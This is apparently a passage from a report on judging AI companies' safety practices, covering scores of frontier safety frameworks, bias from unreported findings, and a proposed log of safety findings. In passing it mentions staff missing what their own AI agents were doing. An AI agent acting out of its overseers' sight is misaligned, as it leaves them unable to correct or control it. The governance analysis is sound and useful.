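Counting papers overstates the share of safety work that resembles academic research and understates the share that protects a product already on sale. Content filtering is the best example. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers about moderation and filtering in their database, yet Anthropic relied on classifiers that filter content when it released its strongest models. People who run such systems have little reason to write for a conference.

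Papers also reveal nothing about decisions, as OpenAI's slowness to use its own research on emotional reliance illustrates.

### What a score for a safety policy can show

Scoring companies' policies gives somewhat more direct evidence of their decisions. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and twelve had done so by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared these frameworks with the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each one from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, covering how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and how it decides what to do. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

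Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known solutions. The scores involve judgement, and SaferAI, which produced them, had helped to write the framework that came third.

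The evaluation is most useful on authority. Most frameworks didn't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. This matters for the explanation based on power because, if a policy doesn't give anyone the right to stop a release, safety staff have nothing to appeal to when a product manager disagrees.

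The scores are much weaker evidence of what companies do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may be more careful in private than on paper, or may break its promises. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. OpenAI scored highest for identifying risks, but the following summer its staff repeatedly missed what their own agents were doing. Meta's score doesn't reflect how it handles its romantic chatbots, because the frameworks cover only catastrophes. Scores can also go out of date quickly. The version of Anthropic's policy that ranked first lasted only until February 2026.

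The documents may become more informative now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. But the fine also gives companies a reason to write frameworks that are hard to break, because a regulator can't easily prove a violation when a company has only promised to consider doing something.

### The findings that nobody hears about

Outsiders rarely learn about a problem that a company found and quietly fixed, which weakens the evidence from the cases, the interviews and the scores. Metcalf and colleagues observed in 2019 that companies seldom talk about products they chose not to launch. Studies of industrial accidents have the same problem. Kroll and colleagues argue that before disasters such as Bhopal and Fukushima, people knew about the hazards but did not act on them. Even if that is true of every disaster they discuss, it does not show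 how often people ignore known hazards, because studies of disasters leave out the hazards that people dealt with successfully.

The distortion can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company's staff make 100 safety findings and the company acts on 80 of them. If one in four of the ignored findings becomes public, but only one in 40 of the findings it acted on, outsiders will hear about five failures and two successes. They will conclude that the company ignores 71% of its findings, when it ignores 20%. A company that ignored 60 of its 100 findings would appear to ignore 94%. Both would look terrible, and the public record would understate the difference between them.

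The distortion runs in more than one direction. Companies advertise some of their successes, as Anthropic did with the safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Outsiders also don't learn of ignored findings if the harm never happens or nobody traces it to the model. A company that discloses a mistake may look worse than one that keeps quiet. For example, outsiders know that Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning because Google described it.

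Interview findings can also be skewed by who agrees to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the most frustrated people may have been the most afraid to talk.

### A log of findings

Better data would have to include findings that led to no action and problems that staff fixed quietly. A company could have employees log a possible harm as soon as they notice it, before anyone has decided what to do. Each entry would record who found it, whether the evidence was a test score, a transcript or someone's judgement, how likely and how serious the harm seemed, and what acting on it would require. Someone would later add who made the decision, what it was and what happened afterwards. Entries would stay in the log even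 if the company took no action.

An analyst could then compare how often the company acted on similar findings reported as scores and as judgements. If it acted on 70% of the scores and 50% of the judgements, the analyst would need about 90 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. The log should also include commercial decisions based on a hunch, because without them nobody could tell whether managers require more proof of danger than of customer demand.

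Deng and colleagues report that teams increasingly record model failures and users' complaints in internal databases, so parts of a log of findings already exist. Kroll and colleagues recommend traceable decisions and an honest review of near misses, which such a log would make easier.

The main obstacle is probably legal. A list of known dangers that a company chose not to fix would help anyone suing it, so lawyers would tell staff to write less. Strauss and colleagues suggest a possible model in a proposal about opening up data from deployed AI systems. Banks in the United States must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and the law protects them from liability for reports they make in good faith. Similar protection could encourage honest entries, but it would have to cover only the log. If it also covered the underlying emails and messages, lawsuits like New Mexico's, which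 revealed what Meta's staff had said about romantic chatbots, could no longer uncover such evidence.

Staff could also leave out awkward findings. An outside auditor could check for this by choosing test runs and internal discussions at random and looking for the matching entries, much as the reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in checked OpenAI's selection of transcripts.
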